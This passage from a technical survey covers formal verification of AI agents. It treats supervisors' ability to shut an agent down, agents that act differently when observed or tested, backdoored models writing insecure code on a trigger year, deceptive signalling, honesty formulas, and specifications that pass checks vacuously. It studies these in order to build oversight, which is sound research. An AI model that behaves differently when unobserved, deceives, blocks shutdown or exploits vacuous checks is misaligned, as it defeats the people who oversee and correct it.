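In an office, this corresponds to two supervisors who read different logs, cannot compare notes and must act together to stop the agent. The construction does not show that the problem is undecidable for a single supervisor. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is decidable when observation is hierarchical, for example when one supervisor sees everything the other sees.

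Another way to make the problem decidable is to consider only memoryless strategies, which depend on what a person sees now. With knowledge operators included, the problem is then Δ₂ᵖ-complete, according to Galimullin and colleagues, so checking large models probably takes a lot of computation. If a memoryless supervisor can succeed, so can one with a memory. But finding no memoryless strategy doesn't rule out success, because a supervisor might succeed by remembering an earlier warning. Under full information, strategies with and without memory make the same ATL formulas true, as Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Changing the Rules of the Game*.

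### Behaviour when nobody is watching

No formula about single runs can express the requirement that an agent treat a request the same way whether or not anyone is observing the agent. A system that always asks for approval meets this requirement, and so does one that never asks. A system that asks only when observed violates it, but each of its runs is also a run of one of the other two systems. A single-run formula that accepts both systems that meet the requirement must therefore also accept the one that violates it.

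Properties that compare several runs are hyperproperties, a term that Clarkson and Schneider coined in 2008. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds the quantifiers "for all runs π" and "there is a run π" to temporal logic. One of their examples comes from computer security and requires that public outputs depend only on public inputs, so that they reveal nothing secret. For the office agent, the task takes the place of the public input, and the presence of an observer takes the place of the secret:

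∀π ∀π′ (always (inπ = inπ′) → always (actπ = actπ′)).

This is too weak for an agent that interacts with its surroundings. If it asks for approval in one run and deletes the file in the other, it will get different replies from its tools. The inputs are then no longer always the same, and the formula holds anyway. A better version is

∀π ∀π′ ((actπ = actπ′) unless (inπ ≠ inπ′)),

which requires the same actions at every step before the inputs first differ.

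Formulas that use only "for all" are comparatively easy to check. The tool runs an ordinary temporal check on two copies of the model together, which turns six states into at most 36 pairs. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs with the same inputs may differ by chance, which makes the formula false even for an agent that ignores observers. One could instead require that every observed run have an unobserved run with the same inputs and actions, and vice versa. This compares only which runs are possible, not how likely they are, so an agent that deletes without approval once in a thousand requests when observed, and half the time otherwise, would pass. Clarkson and colleagues leave formulas with probabilities to future work.

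Mixing "for all" and "there is" also makes checking much harder. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, consider the complete methods infeasible in practice. A method that needs less computation treats the check as a game, in which one player builds the run π step by step and the other tries to answer with a suitable π′. If the second player has a winning strategy, the property holds, but without one the check is inconclusive. Beutner and Finkbeiner extend this method to any sequence of quantifiers. Their examples include knowledge, because "a does not know the secret" means that another run, without the secret, looks the same to a.

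Monitoring does not avoid the difficulty. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explains that if a property requires some run to exist and the number of runs is unlimited, a monitor that has not yet observed such a run cannot determine whether one will still appear.

For a learned model, researchers usually have only behaviour in tests from which to predict behaviour in deployment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, gives an upper bound on the difference. Let I be the mutual information between the agent's inputs and the setting, a measure of how much the inputs reveal about whether this is a test. If the harm from an action lies between 0 and B, the expected harm in tests and in deployment differs by at most

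B · √(2I).

The agent's actions cannot carry more information about the setting than its inputs do. A standard inequality then limits how much the distributions of actions can differ between the two settings, and multiplying that limit by B gives a limit on harm. The last step requires the same action to be equally harmful in both settings, but Santos-Grueiro's definition allows an action's harm to vary between them.

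With B = 1 and I = 0.02 (in natural units), the difference is at most 0.2. If tests and deployment are equally common and the inputs completely reveal the setting, I is about 0.69 and the bound is 1.18, which is useless because the difference cannot exceed 1. For long interactions, I is generally intractable to compute. Santos-Grueiro instead trains two small open models so that a probe, a classifier that reads their internal activations, can no longer distinguish the settings. The training suppressed three kinds of planted misbehaviour. One was writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and it stopped even though the probe could still detect the year. A probe's results are therefore an uncertain guide to behaviour. Santos-Grueiro does not present the training as a guarantee.

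### Honesty

The rule "say p only if you know p" is easy to write:

AG (say_p → K_a p).

Whether a formal property expresses honesty depends on what counts as the agent's local state, because the local state determines which situations the agent can tell apart. For a simple program, the local state is the values of its variables. For a language model, the obvious choice is all the text it has received so far.

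Under that choice, honest mistakes and even some true statements count as violations of the formula. For example, if the model allows for forged approval emails, an agent that relies on a genuine email to say the owner approved still breaks the rule, although most people would call the statement honest.

An agent can also satisfy the formula by guessing. Suppose someone asks whether a forty-digit number is prime, and the agent says yes without working it out. If the number is prime, it is prime in every state, so the agent counts as knowing this and satisfies the formula. It would do so even if it had meant to mislead the user and told the truth by accident. The same is true if the local state is defined as the network's activations.

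Honesty usually means saying what one believes, and beliefs can be false. The formula AG (say_p → B_a p), with belief in place of knowledge, would allow honest mistakes. Someone must then specify which situations the agent considers possible. The designer of a symbolic agent writes that part of the program, but nobody writes it for a neural network. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) distinguishes behavioural properties, which one can specify from observed inputs and outputs, from cognitive ones. The formula with B_a is cognitive, although it looks behavioural, because the truth of B_a p depends on which situations the agent considers possible.

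Even with a perfect account of belief, the rule would cover only part of honesty. An agent that deleted a file at 11 a.m. can mislead a user without breaking the rule by saying "no files were deleted this afternoon", and an agent that says nothing never breaks it.

### Deception and intention

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues avoid the question of inner states by defining belief through behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions and test them in two small games. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome, roughly, if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would accept the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. S deceives T about φ if three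 conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

In one of the games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and either defends or retreats. A second player sees this move but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the second player attacks only if it retreats. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 points by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating.

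When the signaller is weak, this counts as deception. The other player has a false belief, because it acts as if the signaller were strong and would attack if it learned otherwise. The signaller also intends to prevent the attack, because if it were safe from attack anyway, it would prefer to retreat when weak and collect 3 points.

The third condition holds because, under the behavioural definition, the weak signaller has no belief about its own strength. It can see that it is weak, but it would defend either way. Most people would say that it knows it is weak and is bluffing. The definition correctly classifies this as deception, but its account of the signaller's beliefs is odd.

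Sahbane and colleagues check for deception by trying every situation in the game, which makes the check sound and complete. They use it during training to reject deceptive policies, and in both games the agent learned the best honest policy. Another method removes any incentive for the signaller to influence the other player. It worked in the first game but not in the second, where the signaller learned nothing because it could earn points only by influencing the other player.

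The games have a single time step, the other player's policy is fixed, and training starts from a policy already known to be safe. Testing an office agent in every possible situation would mean trying every possible email. Intention is even harder to check, because that requires knowing which policy the agent would choose if its actions had different effects. In a small game one can recompute the best policy, but a deployed language model has no written payoff table, and retraining it under different conditions produces a different model.

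### Good values

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines the alignment of a norm with a value. For a given person and value v, Prf_v(s, s′) is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how much the person prefers state s′ to state s. A norm changes which transitions are possible or where they lead. For example, a 20 per cent tax changes the result of receiving a salary. The norm's degree of alignment is the average of Prf_v over all steps of all paths in the world with the norm. When there are too many paths, one can estimate the average from a random sample.

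Because the definition averages scores across steps, a norm can count as aligned even if one step is disastrous. If 99 steps each score +0.1 and one scores −1, the average is (9.9 − 1)/100 = +0.089, so the norm counts as aligned. The definition also gives every path equal weight, however unlikely, although Sierra and colleagues suggest using probabilities where available. They don't specify how to calculate preferences from the facts that hold in a state, which is where most disagreements about values would arise.

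Montes and Sierra (2020) applied an earlier version of the model to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and defined value equilibria by analogy with equilibria in game theory. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) extended the idea to Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice, under the simplifying assumptions that each action's outcome is certain and that preferences add up. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, found that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values, and offered one based on social psychology. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to starting from preferences. They argue that preferences do not adequately represent values and that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles. Such standards might be easier to write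 as norms, though someone would still have to decide what they are.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask instead whether a particular agent shares a particular person's values, and look for something like a driving test. They represent values by a reward function R. An agent with policy π is ε-value aligned if, in every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε,

where V*(s) is the highest expected total reward anyone could achieve from s, measured by the human's R, and V^π(s) is what the agent achieves. With ε = 0, alignment is exact.

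The main theorem in "Value Alignment Verification" assumes that the agent is rational, meaning it maximizes its own reward function, and that the agent's and the human's reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. An efficient test for exact alignment then exists if the tester can query the agent's weights, rewards, value estimates or preferences between courses of action. The test checks a list of inequalities, one for each way a best action beats a worse one under the human's weights.

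Suppose the features are tasks completed and files lost, and the owner's weights are 1 and −50. The agent can leave a file alone, or delete it and complete one more task. Leaving it alone is better if the weights w₁ and w₂ satisfy −w₁ − w₂ > 0. The owner's weights satisfy this condition, and so do an agent's weights of 1 and −2. In another office, deleting a file might allow ten more tasks. The condition then becomes −10w₁ − w₂ > 0, which the owner's weights satisfy but the agent's do not. The agent therefore passes the test for the first office but would delete files in the second.

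Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries are enough to check ε-alignment across all environments with the same states and reward function. But the tester must construct arbitrary environments and read off the agent's entire optimal policy in each. No one can come close to doing this with an office agent. If the tester can only ask what the agent would do in a given state, exact verification is impossible, because the agent might act differently the next time.

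In a driving simulation with a synthetic human, the best tests were 100 per cent accurate, and one needed only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences produced a test with 72 per cent accuracy. *Value Alignment Verification* has had some influence on robotics. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) takes up the problem, but it measures how closely a robot's path imitates a human demonstration in the environments tested, including simulated ones that the robot had not seen.

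The strongest results in *Value Alignment Verification* also depend on properties discussed earlier. A test based on an agent's reported preferences works only if the reports are honest, and it provides little evidence about an agent that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

### The properties compared

"Checkable" in the last column refers to a finite model of the system unless the entry mentions a learned model.

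| Property | Logic or framework | What must be observable | Checkable in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action limits and prior approval | Temporal logic | Actions, approvals and withdrawals | Yes, and a monitor can enforce them |
| Secrecy | Temporal and epistemic logic | Everything the excluded party can see | Yes, but imaginary runs can make a leak look safe |
| Keeping a supervisor informed | Temporal and epistemic logic | Incidents, and what reaches the supervisor | Yes |
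| Human ability to stop the agent | ATL | Every way to block shutdown, and what the human sees | Yes with full information; undecidable in general with partial information and perfect memory |
| Same behaviour when unobserved | HyperLTL | Inputs and actions in both conditions | Yes for small deterministic models; only by testing for learned models |
| Saying only what one knows | Temporal and epistemic logic | Statements, and the agent's local state | Yes, but for a learned model the formula does not express honesty |
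| Not deceiving | Structural causal games | Payoffs, and behaviour under changed conditions | Only in very small games |
| Good values | Preferences or reward functions | The human's values and the agent's | Only with strong assumptions, such as shared features and truthful answers |

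## Translating written rules without changing their meaning

The office agent's two norms take up one line each, but most real norms are found in staff handbooks, contracts and statutes, and some AI developers train language models on written constitutions. Dantas and colleagues discuss one with 58 principles, used in a training method called Constitutional AI. The principles have no formal semantics, so two of them may conflict, and nobody can prove that a model complies with any of them. To verify such a rule, someone must first turn it into a formula.

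### How errors enter

A translator, human or machine, has to choose labels for the facts a rule mentions, decide which cases the rule covers, and pick the logical and temporal operators. If any of these choices is wrong, a checker can still accept the resulting formula.

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) measured mistakes about which requests a rule covers. It used five public access-control policies that exist both in English and as formal rules. One author and three language models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) worked from the English to write clauses describing requests that a system must always refuse. A program then checked each clause against every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy, to find requests that the clause blocks but the formal rules allow.

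One policy states that only members of the sales department can send, view or search invoices. The obvious clause refuses everyone else, including auditors, whom another rule allows to read invoices. Of the author's 23 clauses that faithfully copied an explicit restriction, 16 blocked something the policy grants. For the models, the share ranged from 50 per cent for Opus to 66 per cent for Haiku. In 97 per cent of the wrongly blocked requests, the permission came from a different rule than the one being translated, so a translator working sentence by sentence will miss it. Without checking, the four lists of clauses would have refused between 16 and 78 per cent of the requests that a policy grants. The explicit restrictions all come from two of the five policies, so the rates may not hold for other documents.

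Small words cause trouble too. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and found that language models identify the basic facts well but combine them badly. In one case that *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* presents, GPT-4o read "unless" as a plain negation when it meant "until". Suppose the office agent must keep a backup unless the owner releases it. The negation reading gives

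always (¬release → keep),

which lets the agent drop the backup only in the very step at which the owner releases it. One step later the duty is back.

### Measured accuracy

The best-known figure on this subject comes from Dantas and colleagues' survey, which reports that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a planning language are semantically correct. Both numbers come from a single benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), built from three toy domains: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The language model reads an English description of a puzzle and writes its starting state and goal in PDDL, the standard input language for planning programs. An algorithm then turns the model's answer and a reference answer into graphs and tests whether they describe the same puzzle.

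Without examples, GPT-4o produced output that a parser could read in 96.1 per cent of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4 per cent, but the output described the right puzzle in 24.8 per cent. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, described the right puzzle in 34.2 per cent after training on the task. Zuo and colleagues also tested o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2. Many errors had little to do with understanding English, because the models added object types that the puzzle's definition did not use. These results come from 2024 models working on puzzles, so they are weak evidence about how a current model would translate an office policy.

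In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini translate 60 *Planetarium* problems into PDDL, with up to two rounds of repair. The output matched the reference in 26.7 per cent of cases, or 41.7 per cent when the prompt included a worked example. Automatic checks, including a second language-model pass as critic, accepted 50.0 and 58.3 per cent respectively. On another benchmark, whose English descriptions were generated from the reference files using templates, 84.2 per cent matched without an example. English that already follows the structure of the formal language is much easier to translate. Rosa and colleagues report the same gap between acceptance and matching for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, especially on problems with durations and quantities.

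Translation into temporal logic shows a similar gap between correct form and correct meaning, at least for older or smaller models. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7 per cent of the time, but formulas with the right meaning only 27.8 per cent of the time. Since 86.2 per cent of its outputs were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, most of the wrong ones passed all three tests. *LTLGuard* (2026) added grammar constraints and retrieved examples to Mistral-7B, a small open model. This raised the share of well-formed outputs from 10.0 to 92.8 per cent, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7.1 to 38.5 per cent.

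Results for stronger models are much better. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (June 2026), Aruta, Improta and colleagues tested translation into ATL, a logic of what agents can bring about, and its extension ATL\*. Two experts wrote 1,100 sentence-formula pairs by hand, 218 of which formed the test set. GPT-5.4 scored 69.4 per cent without examples and 85.6 per cent with a few. A model with only 7 billion parameters scored 84.4 per cent after training on 765 of the pairs.

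Some test sentences have two readings, and a correct answer had to give both. "Every supervisor can stop the agent" is a sentence of this type. With two supervisors, it could mean

⟨⟨h₁⟩⟩F off ∧ ⟨⟨h₂⟩⟩F off,

so that either can stop the agent alone, or ⟨⟨h₁, h₂⟩⟩F off, so that they can do it together. If shutdown requires two keys, the second formula is true and the first is false.

These scores depend on which model judges the translations. A faithful formula may use *patient_discharged* where the reference has *discharged*, so Aruta and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the meaning was the same. They chose Llama-3.3-70B because it agreed with human experts most often, in 81.8 per cent of a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the score for GPT-5.4's own translations fell from 85.6 to 63.4 per cent, mostly because it rejected harmless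 renamings.

*LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, September 2026) tested translations by running them instead of using a judge. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote rules five times for seven applications, including negotiation, voting and argumentation among agents. They wrote the rules in an event calculus, a logic whose rules state which events make a fact start or stop holding. The study then compared the time intervals that these rules produced on data with those from hand-written rules. In all six applications with data, at least one model matched the hand-written rules perfectly or almost perfectly.

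However, Claude did perfectly on voting but sometimes failed on argumentation, where GPT-5 was perfect. Without hand-written rules to compare against, a user would not know which model to trust. The prompts were also far more explicit than a typical policy, with numbered conditions and a list of the available actions.

The remaining errors would matter in an office. Claude sometimes turned "the concession is not objectionable, or no agent objects" into a rule requiring both conditions. Gemini omitted the rule that clears votes when a new round begins, so old votes could count again, like the office agent's old approvals.

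### Vacuous specifications

Suppose an engineer models the office agent but doesn't label any state *delete*, perhaps because the file server logs the action as "remove". The rule always (delete → once approve) is then true, because *delete* is false in every state and an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The checker reports that every deletion was approved, and it would also confirm any other rule about what must hold when a file is deleted.

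A specification is vacuous when it holds only because the situation it covers never arises in the model. Program contracts have the same weakness. *VerusEval* (2026) notes that any program satisfies a contract if no input can meet its precondition, or if every output meets its postcondition.

Vacuity is common in practice. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes Beer and colleagues at IBM, who reported that typically 20 per cent of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs on hardware. Each case pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. In the access-control audit, 12 of the 113 clauses that language models wrote covered no request at all. For example, one policy restricts "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in its data are unregistered. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati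 also deliberately wrote six clauses with the informal names from the prose instead of the system's own, and all six were vacuous.

In May 2026, Moon and Varshney reported a case that is harder to detect. They had language models write specifications for the software around two AI agents and used Dafny, a program verifier, to check the proofs. A fixed template supplied the fields that safety conditions could refer to, such as a record of the files read. They ran the process twice for each agent, and the model could see the agent's code while writing the safety conditions in only one of the runs.

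The template suited the first agent, which reads files, but it had no field for the second agent's task of retrieving documents and answering questions from them. When the code was hidden, the language model used an existing field as a stand-in, and the safety condition still restricted something. When the code was visible, it left that field empty. The condition applied to every entry in the field, and there were no entries in any reachable state, so the condition was trivially true and Dafny proved it. In the office, this would be a rule that every file on the deletion list has an approval, in a formal model that never adds a file to the list.

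The specification had passed three automatic quality checks:

1. It had to parse and have consistent types.
2. The proof had to fail when its main invariant, the statement that holds at every step, lost nearly all its content.
3. The proof had to fail when a language model planted a plausible modelling error in it.

Checks 2 and 3 altered the part of the proof that links the abstract model to the implementation. That part had real content, so it failed, as it should have. The empty condition was among the safety conclusions, which neither check covered. Moon and Varshney also propose testing that every safety condition applies to something non-empty in at least one reachable state. Hiding the code helped here, but using a stand-in field also carries a risk, because a reader has to know what it stands for.

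### Checks on a translation

A vacuity test replaces one part of a temporal formula with something stronger and runs the checker again. Replacing "once approve" with "false" turns the approval rule into "the agent never deletes". If the model satisfies that too, approvals played no part in the original result. This may be harmless, since some agents never delete files, but someone has to check whether that is true of this agent.

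Contradictory assumptions need a different test, because any conclusion can be proved from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), on translating mathematics into formal statements, replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the proof still works. A theorem about the zeros of certain integrals prompted this test. Its translation back into English had passed as faithful, but two of its hypotheses contradicted each other.

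Mutation tests introduce a fault on purpose. For example, an engineer might add an unapproved deletion to the model and expect the checker to reject the changed model. If the rule still passes, either the formula or the labels do not capture the behaviour the rule is about. The tests cover only the faults that a person or program introduces.

A formula can be checked against example traces, which are logs that a person has marked as acceptable or unacceptable. These are good at exposing rules that are too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a program that should return the largest number in a list but returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. The verifier accepts the program because the specification allows any non-negative answer, and this one example reveals the fault. Random examples are less reliable because they can miss rare faults, as random tests of an agent can. The exhaustive comparison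 by Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati avoids this problem and took only a fraction of a second.

In a clause-by-clause review, a person compares each part of the sentence with the matching part of the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models write out this correspondence for readers who don't know the logic, who could then spot an "or" that became an "and". Having a language model do the review is risky. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand, their critic agreed with them on 13. Human reviewers can also miss faults in how clauses fit together, as with the two contradictory hypotheses.

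Applied to the approval rule, the four checks find different faults:

| Fault | Vacuity test | Mutation test | Example traces | Clause review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state in the model has the label *delete* | Finds it | Finds it | Miss it, because the logs have their own labels | Misses it, because the formula is fine |
| "The owner or her deputy" becomes "the owner and her deputy" | Misses it | Misses it, because unapproved deletions still fail | Find it, given a log with one approval | Finds it |
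| An approval never expires | Misses it | Finds it only if a mutant deletes after a withdrawal | Find it only if a log includes a withdrawal | Misses it, because the sentence has the same gap |

The last fault can occur even when the formula translates the sentence faithfully. Every check here compares the formula with a model, a log, a sentence or another rule, any of which may itself be wrong. The access-control audit, for instance, relies on the formal rules being correct. If the company never meant its auditors to read invoices, the mistake was in the rule that let them in rather than the clause that locked them out.

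## Running a model checker on a group of agents

Once the engineer has a formula that matches the rule, a model checker can determine whether a model satisfies it. For a group of agents, much of the work is describing what each agent can do and see. MCMAS, which Raimondi and Lomuscio presented in 2005, can check formulas that combine time, knowledge and correct functioning, and its algorithm is simple enough to run by hand on a small system.

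The usual small example is the bit-transmission problem. A sender must get one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until the bit arrives and sends acknowledgements from then on. In the office, the sender could be an owner who emails the agent either "keep" or "delete", and the acknowledgement would be the agent's confirmation.

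### Describing the agents

An MCMAS input file lists each agent's local states and actions, a protocol that gives the actions available in each local state, and an evolution function that determines the next local state. Imperial College London's *MCMAS v1.2.2*, the tool's user manual, treats the channel as an agent too:

| | Sender | Receiver | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local states | Bit is 0 or 1, acknowledged or not (4) | Has nothing, has 0, has 1 (3) | Its last action (4) |
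| Actions | Send 0, send 1, do nothing | Acknowledge, do nothing | Deliver both ways, only to the receiver, only to the sender, or not at all |
| Protocol | Send the bit until acknowledged | Acknowledge once it has the bit | Any action at any time |
| Evolution | Records an acknowledgement that gets through | Records a bit that gets through | Records what it just did |

All agents act at the same moment. Where a protocol allows several actions, as the channel's does, the checker explores all of them.

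### Finding the reachable states

There are 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations of local states, but some never occur. To find those that do, MCMAS starts with the set I of initial states and repeatedly applies

τ(Q) = I ∪ {g : some state in Q has a transition to g}

until the set stops growing. Here the set grows from 2 states to 8, 14 and finally 18. Among the 30 excluded combinations are all those in which the sender has an acknowledgement but the receiver has no bit.

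MCMAS represents sets of these states as Boolean formulas instead of listing the states. It numbers each agent's local states in binary, which takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ Boolean variables for an agent with n local states, so the whole example needs six variables. The formula for a set is true for exactly the states in that set. The union of two sets is the "or" of their formulas, and the intersection is the "and". The transitions are a formula over two copies of the variables, one for the present state and one for the next.

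The program stores each formula as an ordered binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph of yes-or-no tests that always come in the same order. The diagram for a ∧ (b ∨ c) needs three tests, while a truth table needs eight lines. It tests a first. If a is false, the formula is false whatever b and c are. If a is true, it tests b, and it tests c only if b is false.

How much space this saves depends heavily on the order of the tests. Suppose the formula is true when two ten-bit numbers are equal. A diagram that alternates between the bits of the two numbers has 32 nodes. A diagram that tests all the bits of one number first has 3,071, because it needs a separate branch for every possible value of that number.

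### Finding where an agent knows something

To find the states where K_i φ holds, MCMAS works backwards from the states where φ fails:

1. Collect the reachable states in which φ is false.
2. Add every reachable state in which agent i has the same local state as in one of those.
3. Return the reachable states that are left.

The norm to check is that whenever the sender has an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit:

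AG (acknowledged → K_S (K_R bit0 ∨ K_R bit1)).

The checker starts with the innermost part, "the bit is 0", which is false in nine of the 18 states. In those nine, the receiver has either a 1 or nothing. Step 2 adds the two states in which the bit is 0 but the receiver has nothing, because the receiver can't distinguish them from states in which the bit is 1 and it has nothing. That leaves seven states in which the receiver knows that the bit is 0. By symmetry, it knows that the bit is 1 in seven others, so it knows the bit in 14 states.

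In the other four states, the receiver has nothing and the sender has no acknowledgement. For the sender's knowledge, step 2 therefore adds every state without an acknowledgement, for a total of ten. The remaining eight are exactly the states in which the sender has an acknowledgement. The norm holds throughout the model, and MCMAS reports it as true.

The manual also includes a check that the sender eventually knows that the receiver knows the bit. The check passes only because the input file contains a fairness condition, which limits it to runs on which the channel delivers in both directions infinitely often. Without that condition, the channel could lose every message. The condition is part of the trusted base, and anyone who quotes the result needs to quote the condition too.

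To check O_i φ, MCMAS only has to look for a reachable state that is green for agent i and in which φ is false. The formula is true if and only if there is no such state. To check what an agent knows on the assumption that certain other agents work correctly, MCMAS uses in step 2 only the states from step 1 in which those other agents are green.

### Receivers that break the protocol

Raimondi and Lomuscio check the acknowledgement norm with two faulty receivers. One may enter a red state by failing to acknowledge a bit it has received. The norm still holds, because any acknowledgement that arrives comes from a receiver that has the bit. But the sender may wait forever, so the formula requiring it to eventually know that the receiver has the bit would fail unless the engineer added a fairness condition for the receiver too.

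The other receiver may also acknowledge a bit that never arrived, which again puts it in a red state. The system can then reach a state in which the sender has an acknowledgement but the receiver does not have the bit. The sender cannot distinguish this state from those in which the acknowledgement is genuine, so it no longer knows in any of them that the receiver has the bit, and MCMAS reports the norm as false. This is so even if the receiver has never sent a false acknowledgement, because it could have sent one.

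The norm becomes true again if K_S is replaced by K_S^R, which means "the sender knows, on the assumption that the receiver works correctly":

AG (acknowledged → K_S^R (K_R bit0 ∨ K_R bit1)).

The formula is true in every reachable state, including the one where the receiver has acknowledged falsely and has no bit. An engineer could prove a similar formula about an office agent that confirms every email without reading it, as long as the model colours that behaviour red. That formula would be "whenever the agent confirms, the owner knows, assuming that the agent works correctly, that it has her instruction".

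Such a guarantee has some value because it shows that the protocol is sound if everyone follows it, and not every protocol is. But the proof gives no evidence that the receiver works correctly, which is what an owner is most likely to doubt. If a proof about what a supervisor knows assumes that the supervised agent works correctly, the supervisor still needs another source of information, such as a log that the agent cannot write to.

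### State explosion

Raimondi and Lomuscio measured how MCMAS scales on David Chaum's dining cryptographers problem. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether the payer was one of them, without exposing who it was. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins he can see are the same or different, but if he paid, he announces the opposite. Around a circle, the number of differences between neighbouring coins is always even, so an odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid.

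MCMAS confirmed that when the number is odd, a cryptographer who did not pay knows that one of the other two did, but not which. The protocol works for any larger number of diners as well, which makes it a convenient benchmark. These are the 2005 times for one formula, on a computer with 256 megabytes of memory:

| Cryptographers | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 126 |
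| 7 | 649 |
| 8 | 9,644 |

Going from seven diners to eight raised the time from 11 minutes to 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the memory from 7.5 to 230 megabytes. Raimondi and Lomuscio attribute this jump to the BDD library, which failed to find a compact variable order in reasonable time. Nearly all the time went into building the model, and checking the formula took about a second even with eight diners.

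Checking a group of agents is difficult because the number of joint states is the product of the agents' local state counts. Ten agents with 20 local states each have 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, joint states, and an eleventh agent multiplies that by 20. In a BDD encoding, the eleventh agent adds only five variables to the existing 50, which is why symbolic checkers can sometimes handle such systems. By 2005 they had verified temporal properties of systems with around 10⁴⁰ states. Their success on a particular system depends on how regular it is, which is hard to tell in advance.

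Recent figures vary just as much. *TraceFix* (2026) generates coordination protocols for groups of agents and checks them with TLC, the model checker for the specification language TLA+. The protocols had between 30 states and 7.7 million. Every check finished within a minute, and the median was below one second. The largest model, with seven agents, 17 channels and six locks, took 45 seconds, or about 170,000 states a second. At that rate, checking 10¹³ states would take almost two years.

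Questions about strategies take far longer to check per state. In *ATL\*AS* (2025), a checker that examines states one by one needed more than 27 hours to determine whether a group of agents could make a counter reach its maximum in a model with nearly 500,000 states. A symbolic version of the same tool handled more than three million states in under an hour and a half.

The number of joint actions can also grow very large while the number of states stays small. If ten agents each have five actions, there are almost ten million joint actions in every state. *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames* (2025) tests this with a game that always has ten states. As the number of agents and moves grew, a tool called COOL became faster than MCMAS by grouping joint actions that have the same effect. On another game, about castles, MCMAS was consistently faster.

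### Norms with deadlines

MCMAS has no notation for a duty that begins, runs for three steps and triggers another duty if the agent fails to meet it. *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2015) presents còir, a language for such norms. Each norm has a condition that activates it, a goal, a condition under which it expires and, for obligations, a deadline. The program records violations as facts, so a contrary-to-duty norm can have an earlier violation as its trigger. Maude, a general tool for systems described by rewriting rules, then checks temporal formulas on the result.

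The example is a coast guard with drones, helicopters and boats. At least one member must watch a restricted area at all times. If an unauthorised boat enters, a member must intercept it within three steps, and if none does, a member must report it within three more steps.

The checker also showed that one norm did not mean what it seemed to. To require that exactly one agent intercept each boat, Gasparini and colleagues wrote an obligation whose goal was that the number of intercepting agents equals one. They then checked whether two agents intercepting the same boat always violates this obligation, and Maude returned a run in which it does not. In that run, one agent starts intercepting, which fulfils the obligation and ends it, and another joins later. The intended rule needs both an obligation that some agent intercept in time and a prohibition on more than one agent doing so.

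Deadlines add many states to the check, because every active obligation needs a timer and the timer's value is part of the state. With three agents, two intruding boats and all the norms, the check covered 870,165 states and took 25 hours. Shortening both deadlines from three steps to one reduced this to 75,245 states and 16 minutes.

### Checking the agents' own programs

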